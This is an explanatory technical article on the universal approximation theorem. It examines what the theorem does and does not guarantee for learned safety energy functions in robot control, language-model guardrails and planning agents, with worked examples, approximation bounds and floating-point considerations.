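# The universal approximation theorem and what it guarantees for learned safety energy functions

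## Energy functions that score safety, and why the theorem is cited for them

A safety energy function assigns each state of a system one number, low for safe states and high for unsafe ones. Engineers have long written such functions by hand to keep robots clear of people and obstacles. Where they cannot write one, they now train a neural network to compute the number, and researchers have begun to do the same for language models and for agents that plan ahead. A common mathematical argument for using a neural network is the universal approximation theorem, which states that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as desired. The theorem concerns what networks can compute, so it does not guarantee that a particular trained network will keep a machine safe.

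### Energy, threshold and safe set

Let E denote the energy function and c a threshold that the designer chooses. The safe set consists of all states x with E(x) ≤ c. Control theorists often describe the same set with a barrier function b(x) = c − E(x), which is at least zero on the safe set and negative outside it. Wei and Liu (2019), in *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions*, treat potential functions, safety indices and barrier functions as one family, in which a low value means safety and the threshold is zero.

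Papers on barrier functions use different sign conventions. *Neural Control Barrier Functions from Physics Informed Neural Networks* (Agrawal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) defines the safe set by h(x) ≥ 0, whereas *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks* (Didier, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) defines it by h(x) ≤ 0. Anyone using a formula from one paper with the other has to check the sign convention first.

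*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires that an energy function used for control assign low energy only to safe states, and that some feasible control input always be able to lower the energy. A function can label every state correctly and still fail the second condition, for instance if a car's brakes are too weak to stop it in the remaining distance. If both conditions hold and the controller applies the inputs that lower the energy, the safe set is forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts inside it never leaves.

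### Robots, language models and planning agents

The oldest of the current uses is in robot control, where the energy function usually goes by the name of safety index. Wei and Liu ran their experiments with a hand-written index:

φ = d_min² − d² − k·ḋ

Here d is the distance between the robot and the obstacle, d_min is the smallest distance the designer allows, ḋ is the rate at which the distance changes, and k is a positive weight. If d_min = 1 metre and k = 1, a robot standing still 1.5 metres from a person has φ = 1 − 2.25 = −1.25, which is inside the safe set. If the robot is moving towards the person at 2 metres per second at the same distance, ḋ is −2 and φ is 0.75, which is above the threshold. The index can therefore exceed the threshold before the robot gets too close.

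A separate controller proposes an action for the task, and the safety layer changes that action as little as possible while limiting how fast φ may rise. In the safe set algorithm, the layer acts only when φ reaches zero, and then forces φ down at a fixed rate. In the barrier function method, the layer always applies a limit, which is loose when φ is far below zero and tightens as φ approaches zero. Wei and Liu compute φ's rate of change from its gradient, so these controllers depend on the slope of the energy function as well as its value.

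In a language model, the hidden state is the vector of internal activations computed at each layer for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. An energy function on hidden states maps this vector to a score, which a guardrail can use to steer the model while it is still writing. Energy steering and BarrierSteer are two published systems of this type. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) gives a control-theoretic account for AI agents. It models the agent as keeping an internal state built from its experience, such as the conversation so far, and defines a safety value function on that state. The function is at least zero on the largest set of states within which some policy can keep the agent safe, so it has the same sign convention as a barrier function. An agent that has not yet done anything wrong can already be outside this set if every course still open to it ends in failure.

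Agents that plan by minimising a cost are a third case. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed such an architecture in 2022. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), its cost module outputs a single number for the agent's "discomfort" and has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and includes damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints. The critic is trainable and predicts future values of the intrinsic cost. In the planning step shown in LeCun's lecture slides (2022), a world model predicts the state that follows each proposed action, the cost module scores every predicted state, and an actor searches for a sequence of actions with low cost.

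The intrinsic cost measures discomfort, which includes danger but also things like wasted energy. When costs and rewards are combined in a single sum, success at the task can offset a loss of safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, advises that a planner keep reward, safety cost and constraint separate.

LeCun's more recent work concerns the states to which such a cost would apply. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) reports that Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved in May 2026 that a world model called LeJEPA can recover the variables that govern its observations, up to a rotation. Planning on the learned variables then gives the same actions and the same value as planning on the true ones. The result requires that the true variables follow a Gaussian distribution and that the training data cover them roughly evenly. In tests on a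 simulated two-joint robot arm, even sampling gave near-perfect recovery of the joint angles (an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Data from a goal-directed policy, which visited only a narrow range of positions, never gave an R² above 0.5. A learned cost that takes such a representation as its input inherits the representation's errors.

### Why engineers learn the function

A formula in distance and speed works when those two quantities describe the danger, but it soon becomes awkward when other factors matter. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023) adapted the safety index to highway driving and had to drop the lengthwise part of the closing speed for cars in different lanes. They also state that they did not formally prove that all states reachable under their index lie in the safe set. Agrawal and colleagues describe designing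 barrier functions by hand for specific applications as a significant challenge, and note that older computational methods struggle when the state has many dimensions.

Sometimes the right function is known but too slow to evaluate. Didier and colleagues work with a simulated car whose energy is roughly the smallest total constraint violation among its possible predicted paths. No closed formula exists, but a solver can compute the value at any state. The original safety filter took 176.5 milliseconds on average, while the simulated car needs a new decision every 50 milliseconds. The researchers therefore solved the problem offline at about 10.9 million states and trained a small network on the answers. Their fastest version took 3.0 milliseconds on average.

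Language models are harder because nobody has a formula that turns a vector of activations into a degree of harm, and no solver computes the correct value at a new hidden state. Developers instead fit a network to examples that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe. In every case, the network is the learned energy function E_θ, with parameters θ, and the function it should imitate is the ideal energy function E*. E* is well defined for the simulated car, and anyone with the solver can check it, but the existence of E* for a language model is a hypothesis.

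### The terms of the theorem, on a small example

For example, a cart moves along a straight track, with its position x between −2 and 2 metres. The cart is safe within one metre of the centre. A natural ideal energy function is E*(x) = |x| with threshold c = 1, so the safe set is the interval [−1, 1] and the barrier function is b(x) = 1 − |x|.

A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers without loops. Each unit in a layer forms a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant and applies an activation function, which is a fixed non-linear function of one number. The weights and constants are the parameters θ. A common activation function is the rectifier max(0, z), which returns z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Without activation functions, the layers would reduce to a single linear formula, whose straight-line graph cannot bend at the centre of the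 track. With two rectifier units, the network E_θ(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x) equals |x| exactly.

A function is continuous if its value never jumps, meaning that a small enough change of state changes the value by as little as we like. The function |x| is continuous even though it has a corner at zero. A function that is 0 on safe positions and 1 on unsafe ones is discontinuous because it jumps at the edge of the safe set.

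In finite dimensions, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded, meaning that it includes its edges and stays within a finite distance of the origin. The track [−2, 2] is compact, but an endless track is not, and neither is [−2, 2] without its end points. Compactness matters because a continuous function on a compact set always reaches a largest value, so the gap between two continuous functions on that set has a largest value too.

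The supremum norm measures this worst case. For a compact set K, the supremum error ε is the largest value of |E_θ(x) − E*(x)| over all x in K, however rarely x occurs. Average error weights the gap at each state by how often that state occurs, so a large gap in a rare region hardly changes it.

On the track, average error and supremum error can differ greatly. Suppose that a network equals |x| everywhere except for a V-shaped dip, 4 millimetres wide and 1 unit deep, centred on x = 1.5. Its average error over the track is 0.0005, which would look excellent in a training log. Its supremum error is 1, and at the bottom of the dip the network gives an unsafe position an energy of 0.5, well under the threshold. A planner that searches for low energy may select such a dip. *Towards Safe World Models* describes a related weakness in methods that trade reward against a limit on safety cost. If the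 cost critic is inaccurate, these methods may respect the limit only on average.

### What researchers take from the theorem

Researchers who cite universal approximation rely on it to quite different degrees. Agrawal and colleagues cite it as background, to explain why people tried learned barrier functions. They write that "the universal approximation capabilities of neural networks have spurred interest" in these functions.

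Didier and colleagues approximate a function that is continuous on a compact set, so they conclude that the theorem "guarantees the existence of a neural network" with as small an error as they like. But their proof that the car returns to the neighbourhood of its safe set requires an error bound for the network they actually trained. They assume this bound and suggest checking it statistically on sampled states. They also observe that any continuous network has some finite error on a compact set, which is true but does not ensure that the error is small enough for the proof.

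In *Adaptive Deep Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Sweatland, Patil and Dixon (2024) apply the theorem to a deep neural network (DNN) that approximates the machine's unknown dynamics, while the barrier function is given. They take from the theorem the premise that, for any error tolerance, "there exist ideal DNN weights" that meet it on a compact set. To analyse how their update rule approaches those weights, they also assume a known bound on the size of the weights and a loss that is strictly convex, or bowl-shaped, around them.

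In both proofs the step from existence to training appears openly as an assumption. A looser citation leaves it out, and then four separate claims can pass for one:

1. A suitable target exists. Some continuous function E* on a compact set of states gives every safe state an energy of at most c and every unsafe state an energy above c.
2. Some network is close to it. For a chosen ε, there are parameters θ for which E_θ differs from E* by at most ε at every state in the set.
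3. Training finds that network. Gradient training, which adjusts θ step by step to lower a loss on sampled data, ends at parameters that satisfy the same bound.
4. The deployed system is safe. With the trained network in place, the machine or model stays out of unsafe states when people use it.

The theorem guarantees that some network closely approximates the target function, provided that a suitable target exists. For the simulated car, earlier work had already proved that the target is continuous on a compact set. There is no such proof for a language model, and if a safe and an unsafe situation produce the same hidden state, no function of that state can tell them apart.

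Didier and colleagues compared networks from different stages of training by their average loss on the training data. In their car simulation, networks with a lower loss brought the car closer to its permitted region, and when the error was large, the car no longer returned to it. Average error was therefore informative in this simulation, but the proof uses the supremum error, which a low average does not bound.

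In deployment, safety also depends on the system around the network, such as the control method that uses the energy function. Wei and Liu gave five control methods the same form of hand-written safety index, tuned the parameters, and recorded how efficiently each could work without a collision on four simulated robots. The safe set algorithm had no collision-free result on a two-joint arm, and the potential field method had none on a unicycle robot, while the barrier function method had at least one on each of the four robots. Learning error in the energy function can't explain these differences, because the index was written by hand.

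The cart is a simpler example of the same problem. The two-unit network reproduces |x| exactly, and if the motor sets the cart's speed directly, a controller can stop it at the edge of the safe set. But if the cart has momentum, it may be rolling outwards at 3 metres per second when it reaches x = 0.99. Its energy is then 0.99, which is below the threshold, but no ordinary brake will stop it in the remaining centimetre.

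## What the theorem says, why it holds and how large the network must be

The best-known version of the universal approximation theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer, which is a single layer of units between the input and the output. For a state x with d coordinates, such a network computes

E_θ(x) = a₀ + a₁·σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_N·σ(w_N·x + b_N)

Here σ is the activation function and N is the number of units, called the width. Each w_i·x is a weighted sum of the coordinates of x, and the parameters θ are all the numbers a, b and w.

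### The statement

Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, prove the theorem for activation functions that consist of finitely many continuous pieces and stay bounded on every finite interval. If σ is such a function and is not a polynomial, then:

For every continuous function E*, every compact set K and every ε > 0, there are a width N and parameters θ such that |E_θ(x) − E*(x)| < ε for every x in K.

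If σ is a polynomial, the statement is false. Parameters that meet the bound are approximating parameters.

In the theorem, the width is chosen after the target, the compact set and the tolerance, and it may depend on all three. With rectifier activations, no single width works for every target. On a one-dimensional track, the output of a network with N rectifier units has at most N corners and so at most N + 1 straight pieces. Suppose the energy swings between 0 and 1 a hundred times along the track. A network with ten units has at most 11 pieces, so at least one piece must span a stretch where the energy goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, or the reverse. A straight line misses at least one of those three values by 0.5 or more, so no choice of parameters can bring the network's maximum error below 0.5.

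The bound also holds only on K. For the cart on the track [−2, 2], the function |x| − 12·max(0, x − 2) equals the ideal energy |x| everywhere on the track. At x = 3, where the cart has left the track, it equals −9, which would place the cart deep inside the safe set.

Finally, ε must be greater than zero. A rectifier network's graph is made of straight pieces, so no such network equals x² everywhere on an interval, although some come arbitrarily close.

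### From sigmoids to every non-polynomial activation

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved the theorem for continuous sigmoidal activations, which tend to 0 on the far left and to 1 on the far right. In the same year, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White, in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators*, proved it for any activation that rises from 0 to 1 and never falls, even one with jumps. Funahashi independently published a similar theorem. The rectifier is not one of these functions because it grows without limit. However, two rectifier units can replace each sigmoidal unit, since the difference max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1) is a ramp from 0 to 1.

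*Multilayer Feedforward Networks with a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin, Pinkus and Schocken, 1993) settled which activations work. Among continuous activations, all work except polynomials.

The square function shows why polynomial activations fail. If σ(z) = z², every hidden unit is a quadratic function of the state, and so is any sum of them. On the cart's track, the best quadratic approximation to |x| is x²/2 + 1/4. Its error is 1/4 at the centre, at ±1 and at the two ends, and extra width cannot reduce it. With threshold 1, this energy function would accept positions up to about 1.22 metres from the centre, although the safe set ends at 1 metre.

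Petersen and Zech extend the result to networks of any fixed depth. They start with a one-hidden-layer network that approximates the target, then add layers that approximately reproduce their input. A polynomial activation still fails, because a network of fixed depth with such an activation can represent only polynomials up to a fixed degree.

Another version of the theorem keeps the layers narrow and lets the depth grow. Hanin and Sellke (2017), in *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width*, showed that rectifier networks with d + 1 units in each hidden layer can approximate every continuous energy function on a compact set of d-dimensional states, and that d units are too few. (ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the usual name for the rectifier.) For the cart, d = 1. If every layer has one unit, the network can only rise or only fall as x grows, because each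 layer only rises or only falls as its input grows. The ideal energy |x| falls and then rises, so such a network has an error of at least 1 somewhere on the track, however deep it is.

In more dimensions, *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks Are Not Universal Approximators* (Johnson, 2019) proved that networks whose layers are no wider than the input cannot approximate a function with a bounded, closed-off level set. The boundary of a safe region surrounded by unsafe states is such a level set. *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks* (Kidger and Lyons, 2020) proved universal approximation for other activations, with d + 3 units per layer for an energy function. The result even covers polynomial activations other than straight lines, because with unlimited depth the network's output can reach any degree.

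### A proof for one dimension, with a count of units

The rectifier case in one dimension needs nothing beyond school algebra. Take a continuous target E* on the interval [0, 1] and divide the interval into n pieces of length δ. Let p be the function that agrees with E* at every dividing point, or knot, and runs straight between neighbouring knots. Write t₁, t₂ and so on for the knots inside the interval, and s₁, s₂ and so on for the slopes of the pieces. Then

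p(x) = E*(0) + s₁·max(0, x) + (s₂ − s₁)·max(0, x − t₁) + … + (s_n − s_{n−1})·max(0, x − t_{n−1})

Each rectifier term is zero until x passes its knot, then changes the slope by the right amount. So p is exactly a network with one hidden layer, and n pieces need n units.

We still need to show that p is close to E*. At a point x a fraction λ of the way from one knot to the next, p(x) is a weighted average of the two knot values, with weights 1 − λ and λ. Because E* is continuous on a compact interval, there is a spacing δ such that E* changes by less than ε between any two points in the interval at most δ apart. If the knots are spaced δ apart, both knot values are within ε of E*(x), and so is their average, p(x).

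To turn this into a number of units, one needs a limit on how fast the energy changes. E* has Lipschitz constant L if |E*(x) − E*(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for all pairs of states. The point x lies λδ from the left knot and (1 − λ)δ from the right one, so

|p(x) − E*(x)| ≤ (1 − λ)·Lλδ + λ·L(1 − λ)δ = 2λ(1 − λ)·Lδ ≤ Lδ/2

The last step holds because 2λ(1 − λ) is largest at the midpoint, where it equals 1/2. For L = 4 and ε = 0.05, a spacing of 0.025 is enough, which gives 40 pieces and 40 units. On a track of length 4, a target with the same Lipschitz constant would take 160 units.

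The bound Lδ/2 cannot be improved for interpolation at evenly spaced knots. If the target is a zigzag of slope ±4 that returns to zero at every knot, its interpolant is zero everywhere, and the error at each peak is exactly Lδ/2. Smooth targets have a better bound: if the second derivative of E* never exceeds M in size, the error is at most Mδ²/8. For example, sin(4x) has L = 4 and M = 16, and seven pieces bring its error below 0.05.

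### The proof for many dimensions

A hidden unit depends on the state only through the single number w·x. So if a network can approximate a function g of one variable, it can also approximate g(w·x) as a function of the whole state, with the same number of units. It remains to show that sums of such functions can approximate every continuous target.

Petersen and Zech do this with polynomials. By a classical result, the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, polynomials in the coordinates approximate every continuous function on a compact set. Every polynomial is in turn a sum of powers of weighted sums. For two coordinates, for example,

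x₁·x₂ = ((x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²)/4

so a network that can square a number can also multiply two coordinates.

The powers come from the activation function itself, if it is smooth. Take two hidden units with slightly different weights and divide their difference by the gap h:

(σ((w + h)t + b) − σ(wt + b))/h

As h shrinks, this expression approaches the derivative with respect to w, which is t·σ′(wt + b). Taking k derivatives and then setting w = 0 gives t^k times the k-th derivative of σ at b. If σ is not a polynomial, for every k there is some b at which that derivative is not zero, and dividing by it leaves t^k. If σ is a polynomial, all its derivatives of high enough order are zero, so both the argument and the theorem fail. For an activation function with corners or jumps, Petersen and Zech first average σ over small shifts. The average is smooth, and networks built from the original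 σ can approximate it.

Cybenko's own proof is by contradiction and constructs no network. Suppose that networks of every width miss some continuous function by at least a fixed amount. By the Hahn–Banach and Riesz representation theorems, there is then a distribution of positive and negative weight over K, not zero everywhere, against which every hidden unit integrates to zero. Scaling up a sigmoidal unit's parameters makes it approach a step that is 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other, so the total weight in every half-space must be zero. Sums of such steps approximate any continuous function of w·x, including its sines and cosines, so these also integrate to zero. Those integrals make up the weight's Fourier transform, and a weight whose Fourier transform is zero must be zero everywhere, which is a contradiction.

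Neither proof gives a useful network size. The argument by contradiction gives no width, and the derivative construction needs output weights that grow without limit as h shrinks.

### How the size grows with the dimension

The number of cells needed to interpolate on a grid grows exponentially with dimension. With L = 4 and ε = 0.05, the grid had 40 cells in one dimension. The same spacing gives 40² = 1,600 cells in two dimensions and 40¹⁰, or about 10¹⁶, in ten. If L refers to straight-line distance, even these higher-dimensional grids are too coarse to guarantee an error of at most ε, because a cell's corners lie further apart in higher dimensions. The error bound for a cell becomes Lδ√d/2, which for d = 10 is 0.16 instead of 0.05.

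Richard Bellman named this growth the curse of dimensionality. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, illustrate it with sample points spaced 0.01 apart, which number 100 on a unit interval and 10¹⁰ in a five-dimensional unit cube. Hidden states of language models often have 4,096 coordinates or more. With 40 cells per coordinate, the grid for 4,096 coordinates would have about 10^6,562 cells.

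A grid is only one method, and a smooth target needs fewer parameters. Write k for the number of derivatives that E* has, all of bounded size. Petersen and Zech show that sums of N splines, which are smooth functions pieced together from polynomials, reach a supremum error of order N^(−k/d). They then show that networks with suitable smooth activations can match this. An error of ε therefore takes on the order of (1/ε)^(d/k) parameters. The dimension raises the exponent and smoothness lowers it. The following values are for ε = 0.05 and leave out constant factors, which themselves depend on d and k:

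| Dimension of the state | One derivative | Two derivatives | Four derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 20 | 4 |
| 10 | 10¹³ | 3 million | 1,800 |
| 100 | 10¹³⁰ | 10⁶⁵ | 10³² |

In *Error Bounds for Approximations with Deep ReLU Networks*, Dmitry Yarotsky (2017) proved nearly the same parameter count for the rectifier. His network needs on the order of (1/ε)^(d/k)·log(1/ε) parameters, and its number of layers grows like log(1/ε). His construction covers the region with overlapping patches, approximates the function with a polynomial on each patch and blends the polynomials. Both the polynomials and the blending require multiplication, which rectifier layers can approximate efficiently. With m layers, a network can compute x² on [0, 1] to within 2^(−2m−2), which for ten layers is less than one part in four million.

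Some smooth energy functions do need that many parameters, provided the designer chooses them so that they depend continuously on the target function, meaning a small change in the target changes them only slightly. *Optimal Nonlinear Approximation* (DeVore, Howard and Micchelli, 1989) considers any scheme that describes a target with N numbers and rebuilds an approximation from them. If the numbers meet this continuity condition, the scheme has a supremum error of at least order N^(−k/d) for some target with k bounded derivatives. The result covers neural networks of any architecture, splines and any other scheme that meets the condition.

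The assumption is reasonable for a numerical method that should tolerate small errors in its data, but the theorem does not require it. *Optimal Approximation of Continuous Functions by Very Deep ReLU Networks* (Yarotsky, 2018) drops it, letting the parameters change discontinuously with the target, and reaches an error of order N^(−2/d) for Lipschitz targets. In the ten-dimensional example, this lowers the count from 10¹³ to about 3 million, again without constants. The paper also shows that rectifier networks can do no better in general, so the exponent in the count still grows with the dimension.

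In an extreme case, Petersen and Zech construct a continuous activation function whose graph contains, on successive intervals, every polynomial with rational coefficients. With it, a network with two hidden layers of at most 2d² + d units each, or 210 for a ten-dimensional state, can approximate every continuous target to any accuracy. A single parameter selects the interval containing the right polynomial, and a tiny change in the target can require a distant interval. They point out that no practical algorithm can efficiently find such parameters, so a small parameter count on its own is weak evidence that a network is usable.

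### Targets that need fewer parameters

The lower bounds apply to the hardest function to approximate in a broad class. A particular energy function may have structure that other functions in the class lack, and researchers have identified several kinds of such structure.

Andrew Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved an error bound with a rate that does not include the dimension. Any reasonable function is a sum of waves, each with a frequency vector ω. Let C be the sum of each wave's strength times the length of its ω. If C is finite, then for every N, some one-hidden-layer network with N sigmoidal units approximates the function on a ball of radius r with a mean squared error of at most (2rC)²/N. When 2rC = 1, 400 units are enough for a root mean square error of 0.05, for states of any dimension.

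The proof represents E* as an average of infinitely many steps, each of limited height. If we draw N of these steps at random and average them, their errors partly cancel, and the expected squared error falls in proportion to 1/N. At least one such draw must have a squared error no larger than the expected value, and the average of its N steps is the network.

Using this result for safety raises two difficulties. First, the constant C depends on the target and can grow exponentially with the dimension, as Barron acknowledged. Second, requiring C to be finite is close to requiring the target to be smoother as the dimension d grows; about d/2 bounded derivatives are enough. Putting k = d/2 into the spline count (1/ε)^(d/k) gives (1/ε)², which is again 400 for ε = 0.05. Barron's theorem is therefore consistent with the curse of dimensionality, because it covers only functions smooth enough to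 avoid it.

The other difficulty is that the bound limits only the mean square error, so a network can meet it and still have a narrow dip like the one on the cart's track. Later work largely fixed this. Klusowski and Barron (2018), in *Approximation by Combinations of ReLU and Squared ReLU Ridge Functions with ℓ1 and ℓ0 Controls*, proved a supremum bound for rectifier networks under a stronger condition, which uses the square of the frequency instead of its length. The error falls slightly faster than 1/√N, apart from a factor that grows roughly as the square root of the dimension. Random sampling can control the error at all states at once because each rectifier unit bends along a single plane, and planes are a simple enough family for the errors to average out uniformly. A designer who wants to cite a dimension-free rate for a safety claim should therefore use a supremum version, and must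 also show that the constant for E* is finite and moderate. This may be possible for a hand-written safety index, but the constant can't be computed for a language model because nobody has a formula for E*.

The network can also be smaller when the states fill only a small part of the space around them. A camera image of a two-joint robot arm has thousands of pixel values, but if nothing else in the scene moves, two angles determine them all, so the images form a curved two-dimensional surface. Chen, Jiang, Liao and Zhao (2019), in *Efficient Approximation of Deep ReLU Networks for Functions on Low Dimensional Manifolds*, proved that the exponent in the parameter count then depends on the dimension of the surface, while the number of pixels contributes only a mild factor.

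Their supremum error is measured only on the surface. A smudge on the lens or a deliberately altered pixel moves the image off the surface, where the learned energy can take any value. This is a serious limit for a safety function, because unusual states are often the ones that matter. Including a thin layer around the surface in K would cover them, but the layer has the full dimension of the image space, so the earlier exponent applies again unless E* varies in a simple way across the layer.

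Depth helps when the target has repeated or layered structure. The tent function rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the interval [0, 1], and two rectifier units compute it. Applying the function again to its own output doubles the number of straight pieces. Ten layers, with 20 units in total, therefore produce 1,024 pieces, whereas a single hidden layer needs at least 1,023 units to produce as many. *Benefits of Depth in Neural Networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) uses functions of this type to prove that some deep networks have no shallow equivalent of reasonable size. However, most smooth targets do not have such a repeating pattern, and the lower bounds for the whole class still hold.

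Robot safety offers a more useful kind of structure. Suppose a robot moves near five obstacles and its state is ten numbers, the distance and closing speed for each obstacle. If the energy is the largest of five safety indices, each a function of one obstacle's distance and closing speed, a designer can approximate five two-dimensional functions separately. At 1,600 cells each, this takes 8,000 cells instead of the roughly 10¹⁶ needed to cover all ten dimensions together. Rectifier layers can compute the maximum exactly, since max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a). If each index is within ε of its target everywhere, their maximum is also within ε of the true energy. The reduction depends on knowing the structure and building it into the network. A network that receives ten unlabelled numbers can represent the same function with few units, but the theorem does not guarantee that training will separate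 the inputs by obstacle.

### What finite-precision arithmetic changes

All of these theorems assume exact real numbers, but computers round them. A floating-point number stores a sign, an exponent and a fixed number of binary digits. The format bfloat16, which many language models use, keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 64 and 128 its consecutive values lie 0.5 apart, so rounding alone can change an energy near 100 by as much as 0.25. If the network returns such energies in bfloat16, no choice of parameters can guarantee a supremum error of 0.05.

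Rounding can also ruin a construction that is correct in exact arithmetic. The derivative method above obtains t² from a second difference with output weights of about 1/h². If h = 0.001, those weights are around a million. In 32-bit arithmetic the activation values carry rounding errors of a few hundred-millionths, and the weights magnify them to a few hundredths, which is as large as the tolerance in the running example. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives another example. A small rectifier network from an earlier proof returns the smaller of two real numbers exactly, but in floating-point arithmetic it gives a wrong answer when one input is 1 and the other is so small that it is lost to rounding when the two are added.

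Hwang and colleagues proved a theorem for floating-point networks that is in some ways stronger than the classical one. For most common activation functions, and for any function on the cube [−1, 1]^d, continuous or not, some floating-point network exactly equals the function rounded to floating-point values at every floating-point state in the cube. Exact equality is possible and continuity is unnecessary because the cube contains only finitely many floating-point states.

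The theorem holds even for the identity activation σ(z) = z. Over the real numbers, a network with that activation can compute only a linear function plus a constant, but floating-point rounding is non-linear, and the proof's construction uses this. Some activations that work over the real numbers fail on a computer, such as a function that is constant over the range of finite floating-point numbers and changes only beyond it.

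Exact equality does not remove the curse of dimensionality. There are about 30,700 half-precision (16-bit) numbers between −1 and 1, so a ten-dimensional cube over that range contains about 10⁴⁵ floating-point states. An architecture with N 16-bit parameters has at most 2^(16N) settings, so it needs roughly one parameter per state to be able to match every possible table of outputs. A network that large is a lookup table, and filling it in would require knowing E* at every state beforehand.

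The same paper gives an example of the gap between proving that a network exists and obtaining one in practice. Interval analysis passes a box of inputs through a network and computes a range that is certain to contain every output. Hwang and colleagues proved that for every classifier that is robust to small changes in its input, some floating-point network makes the same predictions and can be proved robust by interval analysis. Yet they report that on the image benchmark CIFAR-10, the best provably robust networks reach less than 63% accuracy, while ordinary networks exceed 99%. The theorem shows that this difference in accuracy isn't caused by a limit on what networks can express, so the cause must be how people find and check the parameters, or how robust a classifier for those images can be.

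The 2025 theorem assumes that the computer adds numbers from left to right and rounds each activation value correctly. Graphics processors often add in a different order, which can change the result, and standard software computes functions such as tanh with small additional errors. *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) removes both assumptions and proves that floating-point networks can still represent every function exactly, for any given order of addition and for activation errors within a known bound. The result covers the rectifier, the sigmoid, tanh and several other common activations.

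They also show that a necessary condition is that the first layer must be able to produce different outputs for every pair of distinct inputs. If that layer gives two inputs the same output, later layers cannot separate them. Cosine meets the classical theorem's condition because it is not a polynomial, but correctly rounded cosine fails the first-layer condition in several number formats. For a safety energy function, the inputs that the layer fails to separate could be a safe state and an unsafe state. *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) shows that a floating-point network can have the correct values together with almost any computed gradients, including gradients of zero everywhere.

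A proof about real-valued networks and a claim about a running program thus concern different objects, and some recent software keeps track of the difference. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for neural networks in Lean 4, a programming language in which a small trusted program checks every step of a proof. An engineer can define a network once and interpret it over exact real numbers, over intervals, or over a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic. The paper proves that the framework's standard method for computing gradients is correct over the real numbers. It also proves that, for basic arithmetic, the 32-bit model gives the same answer as rounding the exact result, as long as no value overflows.

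Proving a universal approximation theorem in Lean over the real numbers would rule out mistakes in the mathematics, but the theorem would still show only that a suitable network exists in exact arithmetic. To apply it to a running energy function, an engineer would have to bound the rounding error of the particular network. The proofs do not cover the code that runs on graphics processors, and TorchLean records as an assumption that this code agrees with the formal definition.

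Explicit arithmetic is also slow. In one test, George and colleagues refined a neural controller and searched for states that violated its stability conditions. This step took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds with the 32-bit model in Lean. Checking a finished result can be much faster. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits, their checker took an average of 0.032 milliseconds per image and confirmed that 318 of 360 test images would keep their correct labels under any change of up to 0.02 in each input value.

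## Checking that there is a continuous target on a compact set

To use the universal approximation theorem for a safety energy function, a designer needs three things that the theorem does not provide: a continuous ideal energy function E*, a compact set that contains every state the system will visit, and evidence that E* describes safety correctly.

### Labels that jump

The most direct target is the label itself, 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe. On the cart's track, this label jumps at 1 metre from the centre, but a continuous function takes almost the same value just inside the edge as just outside it. If that value is 0.3, the function is wrong by about 0.3 on the safe side and 0.7 on the unsafe side. The best compromise is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 on both sides. So no continuous function can have a supremum error below 1/2, however large the network that computes it, and the constant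 function 0.5 already achieves this error.

The average error can still be tiny. For example, a network could return 0 on the safe positions, rise from 0 to 1 over the next millimetre on each side, and return 1 beyond that. Its average error over the track would be 0.00025.

An energy function only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold, so it does not have to equal the label. If the safe set is closed, the distance from x to the safe set is a continuous function that is zero on safe states and positive on all others, so a threshold of zero separates them exactly. But an unsafe state one millimetre outside the safe set has an energy of only 0.001 when distance is measured in metres. A small approximation error can push that energy below the threshold, so a usable target also needs a margin.

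### A continuous target for two separated sets

Suppose that the safe set S and the unsafe set U are both compact and have no state in common. The smallest distance g between a safe state and an unsafe one is then greater than zero. Write d(x, S) for the distance from x to the nearest safe state and d(x, U) for the distance to the nearest unsafe state, and let

E*(x) = d(x, S) / (d(x, S) + d(x, U))

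This function is 0 on S and 1 on U, so its margin is 1. To show that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/g, take two states x and y a distance D apart. Let a and b be the distances from x to S and U, and let a′ and b′ be the corresponding distances from y.

Moving from x to y changes the distance to any fixed point by at most D, so a and a′ differ by at most D, and so do b and b′. Also, the route from the nearest safe state through y to the nearest unsafe state is at least g long, so a′ + b′ ≥ g. The same holds for a + b, so the denominator is never zero. Putting the two energies over a common denominator gives

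E*(x) − E*(y) = (a·b′ − a′·b) / ((a + b)(a′ + b′))

The numerator equals a(b′ − b) + b(a − a′), which is at most (a + b)·D in size. The factor a + b cancels, and

|E*(x) − E*(y)| ≤ D / (a′ + b′) ≤ D/g

No function with these values can have a smaller Lipschitz constant, because it must rise by 1 between the closest safe and unsafe states, which are g apart.

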